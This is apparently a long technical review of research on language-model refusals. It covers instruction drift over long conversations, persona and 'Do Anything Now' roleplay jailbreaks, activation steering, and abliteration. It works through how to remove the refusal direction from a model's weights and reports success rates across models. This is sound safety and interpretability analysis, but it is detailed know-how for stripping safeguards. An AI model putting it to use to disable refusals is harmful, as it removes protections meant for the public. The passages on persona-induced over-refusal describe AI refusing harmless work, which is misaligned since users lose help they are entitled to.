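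They also had models rewrite a passage under strict rules for eight turns while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. To estimate where the divergence *D* would settle, they fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next:

Δ*D* = *a* + *bD*

The change is zero when *D* equals −*a*/*b*, the estimated resting level. Dongre and colleagues treat a negative *b* as evidence of a force that pulls the model back toward that level, but *b* would also be about −1 if the divergence simply varied at random around a fixed level. Without reminders, the fitted values were −1.05 for Llama-3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama-3.1 8B. These results are better evidence of a plateau than of a restoring force, and a plateau can still be far from what the instruction asked for.

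*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found that, without reminders, a model's persona was still fading at 28 messages. The study ran 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Two of the four models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, were open-weight. Judge models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. With no reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

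Leins and colleagues point out that both findings can be true. In a customer conversation, the other speaker keeps asking about the booking or the order, which brings the goal back into the recent text. In their study, the friend never restated the student's symptoms.

They also left out mild and default versions of the student, because earlier work had found almost no drift in those. This suggests that a model drifts mostly when it is instructed to behave very differently from usual. In a strict model, an instruction to be permissive may therefore fade more than an instruction to keep refusing, but neither study measured refusals, so this is untested.

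### What reminders can restore

Repeating an instruction usually helps. In *DIAL*, restating the concept in every user message kept the score at 1.27 in the tenth turn, compared with 0.20 when the instruction appeared once. Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, which reduced average divergence by 6–12% and raised a judge model's ratings by 16–27%. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated resting level for Llama-3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but slightly raised it for the 70B model, from 14.8 to 15.7.

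Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22–27%. The most effective method, which slowed it by 87%, used a separate model to identify which symptoms had faded and write a specific correction. Waiting until the student had drifted before sending a reminder was no better overall than sending one on a fixed schedule. None of the methods stopped the decline completely.

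Changing the attention calculation can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, increases the model's attention to the system prompt while the model runs, without altering the weights. They report that it balanced instruction-following and general performance better than repeating the prompt did.

Of these, the off-topic tests come closest to testing how reminders affect refusals. Lei and colleagues added text after each question that directed the model back to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and it still answered 98.3% of valid ones. Gemma-3 27B's refusals rose from 18.2% to 69.3%, but the share of valid questions it answered fell from 73.7% to 37.1%. The added text also made the model state whether it would answer before answering. This may account for some of the improvement, so the result doesn't show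 the effect of a reminder alone.

### Refusals after earlier answers

What a model has already agreed to do in a conversation can also change whether it refuses later requests. Lei and colleagues tested this with the human resources assistant. They began each conversation with a disguised off-topic question that the model was likely to answer, then asked another off-topic question. The table shows how often the model refused that kind of question when it was asked on its own, then how often it refused after the earlier answer.

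| Model | Plain off-topic questions | Disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% → 53.0% | 68.9% → 2.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.7% → 99.1% | 74.2% → 23.3% |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.6% → 58.7% | 66.7% → 8.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9% → 80.6% | 94.9% → 69.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% → 99.3% | 92.9% → 29.2% |

The rule against disguised questions had less effect in every model after just one answer. The conversation was still too short to have diluted the system prompt. More likely, the model followed the example of its own answer, which conflicted with the system prompt's instruction.

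Earlier valid questions had a smaller effect. Llama and Phi-4 refused an off-topic question to the bank assistant less often when more valid questions came before it. Gemma and Mistral changed between 3% and 6% of their decisions, and Qwen-3 changed almost none.

Refusals of harmful requests may hold up better than this, because training has built them into the weights, so they don't depend on an instruction at the top of the conversation. The results apply more directly to an operator's own rules. A system prompt that relaxes refusals is also only text in the conversation, so by the same reasoning an early refusal could become an example that leads to more refusals. How often this happens is unknown, because Lei and colleagues tested only the effect of earlier answers.

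## Roleplay and persona framing

A roleplay gives the model a character to play, such as a villain in a story or a blunt doctor. The same kind of roleplay can remove most refusals from one model and none from another, and some characters make a model refuse more.

### Why a character can work where an order fails

A base model learns to continue text by many kinds of speakers, including doctors and murderers in novels. Fine-tuning then makes one speaker, a helpful and harmless assistant, the default. On this account, the model refuses when it predicts that the assistant would refuse. An order never to refuse is still addressed to the assistant, and refusal training teaches the model how the assistant responds to such orders. When the model is given a character to play, it predicts that character's words instead, and the character might not refuse.

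Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default speaker inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, and averaged the residual-stream activations over the replies to get a vector for each character. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant, with reviewers and consultants at one end of the range and ghosts and bards at the other. The assistant itself was almost at the reviewers' end. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant's average activations and the characters'. They also ran the Gemma replies through Gemma's base model and found nearly the same pattern, so the model probably learns its range of characters before it learns to be an assistant.

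Steering the models away from the assistant end made them take on other characters more fully. Steering along the axis also changed how often character-based jailbreaks succeeded, and keeping the activations within their normal range made the models more resistant to them. This is good evidence that leaving the default persona can weaken refusals.

But a model can adopt a role without leaving that persona. When asked to be a lawyer, for example, the unsteered models typically described themselves as language models that could help with legal questions. A role like this may not affect refusals at all.

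Roleplay can also change the request itself. A model may write a threat for a villain in a novel but refuse to write one to send to a neighbour. Tests of roleplay often combine a character with a fictional setting, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the refusals.

### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known roleplay jailbreak, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, spread on Reddit from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It told the chatbot to play an AI that had no rules. Users kept posting new versions as older ones stopped working. Researchers still use it as a test, for example in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026).

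### Steering a model towards compliance

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied how the refusal direction interacts with a persona direction, a direction in the residual stream associated with a character trait, in this case compliance. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B one set of system prompts that called for full, direct answers and another that called for evasion and refusal. They defined the "compliant" direction as the average difference in activations between the two sets.

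They then asked the models StrongREJECT's harmful questions under an ordinary system prompt and added this direction at layer 20 while the models ran. In some tests they also removed the direction again, removed a random direction instead, or added the refusal direction.

Each response fell into one of three classes. It was a "refusal" if its first 500 characters contained a refusal phrase. Otherwise, it was a "bypass" if either of two judges considered it harmful, and "degenerate" if neither did. The table gives the three percentages in that order.

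| Change while the model runs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 / 1.0 / 1.6 | 69.0 / 5.1 / 25.9 |
| Compliant direction added at layer 20 | 1.6 / 42.2 / 56.2 | 31.9 / 30.0 / 38.0 |
| Added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8 / 1.6 / 1.6 | 67.1 / 6.4 / 26.5 |
| Added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9 / 10.2 / 3.8 | 75.7 / 12.8 / 11.5 |
| Added, then a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 / 44.4 / 54.0 | 32.3 / 30.4 / 37.4 |
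| Added, with the refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 / 95.8 / 1.6 | 23.0 / 66.1 / 10.9 |
| Added, with the refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 / 30.7 / 26.5 | 69.6 / 16.9 / 13.4 |

Steering almost eliminated Llama's refusals, but fewer than half of its responses were harmful answers. Even those seem to have contained little useful detail. Llama's average StrongREJECT score was 0.07 out of 1, and another judge rated the harmful information in its responses at 0.61 out of 3 on average. The 150-token limit on responses may have lowered both scores.

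The effect on Qwen was weaker. It already refused less often than Llama, and steering cut its refusals by slightly more than half.

Zhong and Li describe degenerate responses as typically incoherent or off-topic, but the class probably also includes coherent, harmless answers. It contains 25.9% of unsteered Qwen's responses, and an unmodified chat model rarely produces that much nonsense. Both steered models answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently. So Llama's 56.2% degenerate rate doesn't mean that steering made its answers incoherent or off-topic on more than half of the harmful questions.

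### Whether the model computes a refusal and then suppresses it

According to earlier research, a model refuses in three stages. It detects harm in the request, combines the evidence along the refusal direction, and turns the result into words in its late layers. Zhong and Li conclude that the compliant direction acts at the last stage, so the model still computes a refusal but does not express it.

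Their most striking figure, the recovery to 96.8%, is weaker evidence than it looks. In that test, the software added the compliant direction at layer 20 and removed it at the same layer, so the activations ended up close to where they had started. Removing the direction at layer 18 had no effect, but layer 18 comes before layer 20, so that removal could not have undone the steering.

The test at layer 22 is more informative because two layers had already processed the altered activations. Removing the compliant direction there brought Llama's refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. The effect therefore depends on the compliant direction and can still be largely reversed two layers later.

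Adding the refusal direction back gives less clear results. It restored some of Llama's refusals at layer 22 but almost none at layer 14, which fits the idea that the suppression happens late. But the addition at layer 14 may have damaged the output. One judge, Llama Guard, labelled 98.1% of the layer-14 responses unsafe, while the judge that looked for harmful information gave them an average of only 0.01 out of 3. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a separate kind of failure, and base their conclusion on the removal tests instead.

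Another possible explanation is that the compliant direction partly cancels the refusal direction. Zhong and Li rule this out because the cosine between the two is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would mean exact opposites. But they scaled the compliant direction to three times a reference length, which in Llama moves the activations against the refusal direction by 3 × 0.18, or about half the reference length. They don't report how strong the refusal signal was, so it's unclear whether this shift is enough to matter. Cancellation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since the opposing component was larger in Qwen but the effect was smaller.

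The experiment's biggest limitation for roleplay is that it changed activations directly instead of using a roleplay prompt. Steering at layer 20 cannot change how earlier layers process the request, including any harm they detect in it. A roleplay prompt enters at the first layer, so it could change whether the model classifies the request as harmful. The compliant direction also came from instructions about answering and withholding, so it is closer to an attitude towards requests than to a character. The experiment tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether larger models or models that reason before answering behave the same way.

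### Disclaimers followed by compliance

Bosco and Srinivasan tested actual roleplay prompts, mainly on Falcon-Mamba-7B. This open-weight model carries information from earlier tokens in a running state instead of using attention as a transformer does. With a DAN roleplay prompt, it carried out 81.5% of 200 harmful requests, as classified by Llama Guard. In a separate test without roleplay, the figure was 10.5%.

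They then strengthened the refusal direction while the model ran, which reduced the roleplay's success rate to 30.0%. The same method worked better against a jailbreak that supplies the start of a compliant answer (98.0% to 5.0%) and one that presents the request as fiction (87.0% to 16.5%).

Their explanation is that the character remains in the context and keeps influencing each new word. With the refusal direction strengthened, 169 of the 200 responses opened with a disclaimer, but at least 28 of those went on to comply. Without this steering, only 13 responses opened with a disclaimer. The pattern therefore came mostly from steering the model towards refusal during a roleplay, and an ordinary DAN prompt doesn't usually produce it.

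Bosco and Srinivasan next measured what the roleplay text added to the activations on a harmful request, and tried removing that persona direction. The second column of the table shows the DAN roleplay, and the third shows a stronger persona prompt.

| Change while the model runs | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Refusal direction strengthened | 38.0% | 77.0% |
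| Persona direction suppressed | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona direction alone restored almost no refusals. In Zhong and Li's experiment, removing the compliant direction was enough to restore refusals, but that direction was also the only thing they had added. A real roleplay prompt seems to do more than shift activations along a single persona direction. The combined method was unreliable too, failing in different ways on two other models, RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

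The two studies also found persona directions that relate differently to the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhong and Li's compliant direction pointed slightly away from it, while the direction that Bosco and Srinivasan's roleplay text added to the residual stream pointed substantially towards it, with cosines of 0.52 to 0.65. Llama may have learned to associate jailbreak text with harm, whatever the request inside it. Consistent with this, a harm detector trained on the activations of plain prompts flagged every harmless request wrapped in a jailbreak template, on both Llama and Mistral. On RWKV-6, however, the detector missed every harmful request wrapped in the DAN text.

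### How much depends on the model

The stronger persona prompt succeeded on 98.0% of harmful requests to Falcon-Mamba, 97.0% to Mistral-7B and 1.0% to Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate test without a persona, Llama carried out 2.5%, so the prompt did not appear to make it more compliant. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute Llama's resistance to heavier safety training.

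A character can also change how a model represents harmful answers internally. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its residual stream that predicted the choices. They measured activations along this direction while the model processed prewritten answers. Harmful answers scored well below harmless ones for the default assistant, but scored higher when a prompt gave the model an "evil" character.

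When Gilg and colleagues steered the activations further along this direction, the evil character appeared to become more evil, but the default assistant did not measurably change in that respect. Neither result shows how often the evil prompt alone led Gemma to answer harmful requests. Some models may not even take on the character an operator prompts for, as with Phi-4 in *DIAL*.

While building a dataset to train hate-speech detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, compared direct requests for hateful statements with requests to write them in the voice of a described character. They gave each hosted model 3,400 prompts of each kind and found a large difference between models.

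| Hosted model | Refused direct requests | Refused persona requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100.0% | 87.7% |

These are closed models, so the figures don't directly apply to models people run themselves. The persona prompts also presented the task as writing for a novel, so the character may not have caused the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases, so the rates are rough.

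Five open-weight models also generated text, but only from the persona prompts. Llama-3.1-8B produced usable text for 99.2% of the prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B for 67.1%. These rates don't show what the persona contributed, because the models weren't also given direct requests. Half of the prompts asked for a positive view of a group, and the judges labelled only 18.7% of Llama's statements hateful.

Llama's compliance was near-total here but only 1.0% in Bosco and Srinivasan's test, probably largely because the requests differed. Zhang and colleagues asked for two or three sentences of a character's opinions, while Bosco and Srinivasan's harmful requests included some for instructions. A model that will voice an unpleasant character may therefore still refuse to give practical help with a crime.

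### Characters that increase refusals

A persona can also cause over-refusal. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open-weight models with 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. They asked the models how such a person would label a text, for example by rating how offensive it was. The models didn't have to speak as that person, which is a much lighter use of a persona than full roleplay.

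On the offensiveness task, the personas raised Qwen1.5-32B's refusal rate from zero to 17.3%, Gemma 2 9B's from almost zero to 13.2%, and Llama 3 8B's by 14.1 percentage points. Several other models, including Llama 3.2 3B and both Qwen2.5 models, almost never refused with or without a persona.

Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 4.3% for a man across the models and the two more sensitive tasks. This is probably because a mention of race next to an offensive text resembles requests that developers train models to refuse. If so, the wording of a character description can trigger refusals even when the task is harmless.

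Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues estimated that the choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing of the prompt. That order applies to harmless labelling tasks, but results for harmful requests also differ widely between models. A persona's effect on one model is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another.

### When the conversation turns practical

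The type of request may also affect whether the model stays in character. Lu and colleagues tracked activations along the Assistant Axis during conversations and found that coding, how-to questions and other well-defined tasks kept the models close to the default assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. In one roleplay with Qwen 3 32B, ordinary how-to requests drew the model back towards the assistant.

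This effect is separate from instruction drift because it depends on what the user asks, not on the conversation's length. A character could therefore affect refusals unevenly within a single conversation. The model might play a convincing villain through pages of dialogue but still refuse when the user asks for working instructions, partly because that kind of question returns it to its assistant persona. Lu and colleagues measured the persona in these conversations but did not measure the refusal rate from turn to turn, so how often this happens is unknown.

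## How abliteration changes the weights

The original form of abliteration changes the matrices in a model's weight file so that their output has no component along the refusal direction.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found this direction in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and averaged the residual-stream activations over each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

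*d* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

Dividing *d* by its length gives *r*, a vector of length 1 that points the same way. A request for a phishing email and a request for a cake recipe differ in subject, length and wording as well as in harmfulness. Averaging over many requests cancels out most of those other differences and leaves whatever consistently separates the two sets.

Activations vary across the model, so the calculation gives many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues rejected any that might work simply by preventing the model from producing a word such as "I", and kept the one that worked best for each model. They see the result more as proof that such a direction exists than as a careful study of how to find it.

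The unmodified models refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding *d* to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that refusal depends on the direction and that the direction can cause refusal, rather than merely accompany it.

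A prompt can suppress the same direction that abliteration removes from the weights. When Arditi and colleagues added an optimised string of characters to harmful requests, the component along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B fell to about the level of a harmless request. Attention heads that normally attended to the request shifted their attention to the added string. This result comes from one string on one small model.

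### Removing the direction from an activation

To remove the direction from an activation *x*, the software first computes the dot product *r*·*x*, which measures how far *x* extends along *r*. It then subtracts that amount of *r*:

*x*′ = *x* − *r*(*r*·*x*)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show what happens. Let *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and let *x* = (2, 4, 1). The component along *r* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 4.4. Subtracting 4.4 × *r*, or (2.64, 3.52, 0), gives

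*x*′ = (−0.64, 0.48, 1)

The component of *x*′ along *r* is −0.384 + 0.384 = 0. The third number in *x*′ is unchanged because the third number in *r* is 0.

A different request produces a different activation, such as *x* = (−1, 2, 1). Its component along *r* is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, so *x*′ = (−1.6, 1.2, 1), whose component along *r* is also zero. The formula subtracts the entire component along *r* from any activation, so rewording the request cannot bring it back.

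Subtracting a fixed 4.4 × *r* from both activations would remove the first one's component along *r* but leave the second with a component of −3.4.

### Removing it from the weights

Abliteration gets the same result by changing the weights instead of intervening while the model runs. The residual stream contains only what the model's matrices write to it, so if none of them can write along *r*, the stream has no component in that direction to remove.

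A matrix *W* takes an input vector *t* and adds *Wt* to the residual stream. The edit is

*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*)

Here *r*ᵀ*W* contains the component of each column of *W* along *r*. The formula applies the projection from the previous example to each column separately. If the columns are the two activations above, (2, 4, 1) and (−1, 2, 1), then *r*ᵀ*W* = (4.4, 1), and the columns of *W*′ are (−0.64, 0.48, 1) and (−1.6, 1.2, 1).

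A matrix's output is always a weighted sum of its columns, so if none of the columns has a component along *r*, the output can't have one either. For *t* = (3, −2), the original matrix outputs (8, 8, 1), which has a component of 11.2 along *r*, while the edited matrix outputs (1.28, −0.96, 1), which has no component along *r*.

The edit also discards the values 4.4 and 1, which nobody could work out from *W*′ alone. Restoring the original behaviour therefore takes either the original weights or further training.

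### Why the two methods are equivalent

Let *x* be the residual stream just before a matrix writes to it. Afterwards it is *x* + *Wt*. Removing the direction at that point gives

*x* − *r*(*r*·*x*) + (*W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*))*t*

If *x* already has no component along *r*, then *r*·*x* is zero and the expression becomes *x* + *W*′*t*, which is what the edited matrix produces without any intervention.

The same argument then applies to each later matrix in the model. It only works if the residual stream starts with no component along *r*, so the edit must include the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's first vector. The edit must also include every attention and MLP matrix that writes to the stream, any matrix that adds information about token positions, and any constant terms added to the outputs. If it misses one of these, that part can write along *r* again.

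Some versions of abliteration don't meet this condition. For example, the difference-in-means edit that Young tested left the embedding matrix unchanged, so it only approximates removal at every point.

### Where the guarantee stops

Some models, including Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, normalise a matrix's output and multiply each entry by its own learned factor before adding the result to the residual stream. The multiplication can bring back the component that the edit removed. Suppose an edited matrix produces (4, −3, 0), whose component along *r* is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. If the learned factors are 1, 2 and 1, the residual stream receives (4, −6, 0), with a component of 2.4 − 4.8 = −2.4. Young found that correcting one version of the edit for these factors reduced the remaining refusals in all four models tested.

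Setting the component along *r* to zero may also disturb how the model processes harmless requests, since their average component might be, say, 1.5. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) therefore treats refusal as depending on the component plus a constant offset. Its method removes the component and then adds a chosen amount back. On ten models, this controlled refusal more precisely than existing methods, and it worked on some models where removal alone produced incoherent text. Some later versions of abliteration instead adjust *r* first, removing the part it shares with the average harmless activation.

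The most important limit is that the mathematical guarantee about the model's vectors does not guarantee that the model will stop refusing. An edited model can still refuse if other directions carry enough information to produce a refusal, as Llama-2 did under its default safety prompt. Later layers can also partly make up for a missing component, an effect called self-repair, but Young did not measure how much of this occurred in the edited models.

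### How it differs from steering and fine-tuning

| | Activation steering | Abliteration | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Activations, every time the model runs | Some weight matrices, once | Weights, over many training steps |
| What it needs | Software that intervenes during each run | Requests to compare, but no answers | Example answers, or a way to score answers |
| Is the change in the model file? | No | Yes | Yes |
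| Can it treat requests differently? | Yes, if the software checks each one | Not by design, since every input gets the same edit | Yes, if training teaches the difference |

Steering is more flexible because software can apply it selectively. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) added a refusal vector only when a request's activations resembled those of harmful requests. Across seven models, this increased refusals of harmful requests and left refusals of harmless ones largely unchanged. Adding the vector for every request increased refusals of both.

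Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, and people used it for this before abliteration. It usually requires harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The original form of abliteration needs no answers and no training steps. But it can only remove something the model already computes, while fine-tuning can also teach the model a new way of answering.

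### One direction or several

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper refers to "a single direction", which later researchers have disputed. Part of the disagreement is about what the phrase means, because one direction may be enough to control refusal even if other directions can control it too.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until removing it suppressed refusals, adding it caused them, and removing it left answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged. They then looked for groups of directions that all worked. Each group formed a cone, which contains every mixture

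*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

of *n* perpendicular directions *b*, where none of the amounts *λ* is negative. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models. Bigger models may simply have more room for alternatives, as Qwen 2.5 14B has 5,120 numbers in each activation and the 1.5B version has 1,536.

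Removing one direction can suppress refusal even if several directions control it, likely because the directions affect each other across layers. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the mean-difference direction with an optimised direction perpendicular to it, and found that removing either one also weakened the other in later layers. Perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other within a single activation, but later layers can combine them.

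They therefore looked for directions that did not affect each other in this way at any layer, and found several that still suppressed refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing the mean-difference direction. This is the strongest evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. However, they optimised every direction toward the same target answers, which they had generated by removing the mean-difference direction, and they acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

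*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) also found that one dominant direction predicted refusals, as did other perpendicular directions. This is weaker evidence than intervention, because a direction can predict refusals without causing them. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) generalises the mean-difference method by summarising harmful requests with several points instead of one average, and deriving a direction from each point. Removing several directions suppressed refusal better than removing one in that study, but each extra direction removed also reduces the model's capacity for other work.

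Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested most directly how many directions are needed, in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They removed or added one, two, three or five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and using more brought little or no improvement. Different methods of calculating the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about these refusals, since many directions work but only one needs to be removed.

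However, when an instruction told the models to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control their refusals of harmless requests. Wang and colleagues used only 50 examples for each condition and two fairly small models, but the finding suggests that an edit aimed at safety refusals may leave a model able to refuse when its system prompt tells it to.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of these directions had about the same effect on how often the model refused, but the style of refusal depended on which one was added.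 For instance, directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced warnings about illegality.

The paper concludes that the directions act as a single control over how much a model refuses. In its main results, however, the directions were applied so strongly that the models refused nearly every request, harmful or not, and any strong enough push towards refusal could have that effect. The results at lower strengths are better evidence, because refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together there too.

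Removing directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but that the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Yet on a shared pool of requests that the models had refused, removing the same direction stopped only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model, which is hard to reconcile with the near-elimination of safety refusals. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 69.5% to 87.1%. The result of an edit can therefore depend heavily on which refusals were used to calculate the direction, even if a single direction is enough.

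Arbitrary-rank ablation, a later method that Heretic now uses by default, optimises a change to each chosen matrix without identifying a refusal direction. The aim is to make the matrix's outputs on harmful requests more like its outputs on harmless ones, while keeping its outputs on harmless requests nearly the same.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. They say its meaning is unclear and that the name "refusal direction" describes only what it does.

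Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by looking at activations at two different tokens. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

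Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the earlier token. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

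One difficulty is that "No" is both the correct answer and a word that often accompanies refusal. In a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that a model that answers "No" has not declined to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing words associated with refusal. Their main result still holds, because only the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment. But the refusal direction may affect how the model words its answers more than whether it decides to refuse.

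Other models show a similar separation between harm and refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model that detected harm in its middle layers and produced refusals mainly in its late ones. At every layer, the change that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction. However, the link between harm and refusal may vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two and on broader moral content in a third, while the fourth was unclear.

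If recognising harm and refusing are separate in the model, an abliterated model may still recognise that a request is harmful but no longer refuse because of it. Zhao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still represented them internally as harmful, but they did not test abliteration in the same way. Continued recognition of harm might explain why some edited models warn that a request is illegal and then answer it.

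*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in models that write out their reasoning before answering, refusal depends on both the residual stream and the written reasoning. Steering was more effective when the model could write new reasoning under steering than when it had to keep reasoning written without it. Reasoning written under steering also made the model more likely to comply after the steering had stopped. A weight edit is active during both the reasoning and the answer, so its effect should resemble that of steering with new reasoning. But if another mechanism still produces reasoning that ends in refusal, that reasoning becomes part of the context and can lead the edited model to refuse.

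## How much refusal remains after abliteration

Abliteration usually lowers a model's refusal rate, but the share of refusals that remains ranges from almost none to almost all. This share can differ greatly even between two releases from the same developer.

### An early comparison with roleplay

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues compared their weight edit with prompt-based jailbreaks on HarmBench's 159 standard requests, using each model's default system prompt. One jailbreak used human-written templates similar to "Do Anything Now". The models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives attack success rates according to HarmBench's classifier.

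| Model | Request alone | Human-written templates | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 31.5% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 42.2% | 78.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The edit succeeded more often than the templates on every model. But the choice of model mattered at least as much as the method, since the templates succeeded more often on Qwen 7B than the edit did on Llama-2 7B. Much of Llama-2's resistance comes from its default system prompt. Without that prompt, the edit succeeded on 61.0% to 79.9% of requests.

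The comparison also understates how well templates can work. One success in 159 requests would be a rate of about 0.6%, so the template figures, which go as low as 0.1%, must average several attempts at each request. Someone who tried several templates could succeed more often than the average suggests.

### Five pairs of older and newer models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic's developer, reports that standard abliteration usually works on older models but "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. He also created arbitrary-rank ablation, which he presents as the solution, so his claim needed an independent test.

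Young tested it in November 2026 on five pairs of models. Each pair is an older and a newer release from the same developer, 9 to 23 months apart. In four pairs, the models have 22 to 32 billion parameters. The fifth pair is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a newer one with 4 billion.

Every model received three direction-based edits. The first removes the ordinary mean-difference direction. The second removes that direction after subtracting the part it shares with the average harmless activation. The third removes up to four directions. The small Qwen models received a fourth direction-based edit. Young also applied arbitrary-rank ablation, which doesn't use a refusal direction, to every model.

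Heretic tried 100 versions of each edit. It used a phrase search to count refusals on 100 development prompts, and measured the KL divergence at the first reply token for 100 harmless prompts. Young kept the version with the fewest refusals among those with a KL divergence of at most 0.1. The chosen models then answered 972 other harmful prompts, and WildGuard labelled the refusals. A different judge or a phrase search would have given somewhat different rates.

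The table shows the refusal rate of the older release, then that of the newer one. The third column averages the direction-based edits.

| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits | Arbitrary-rank ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
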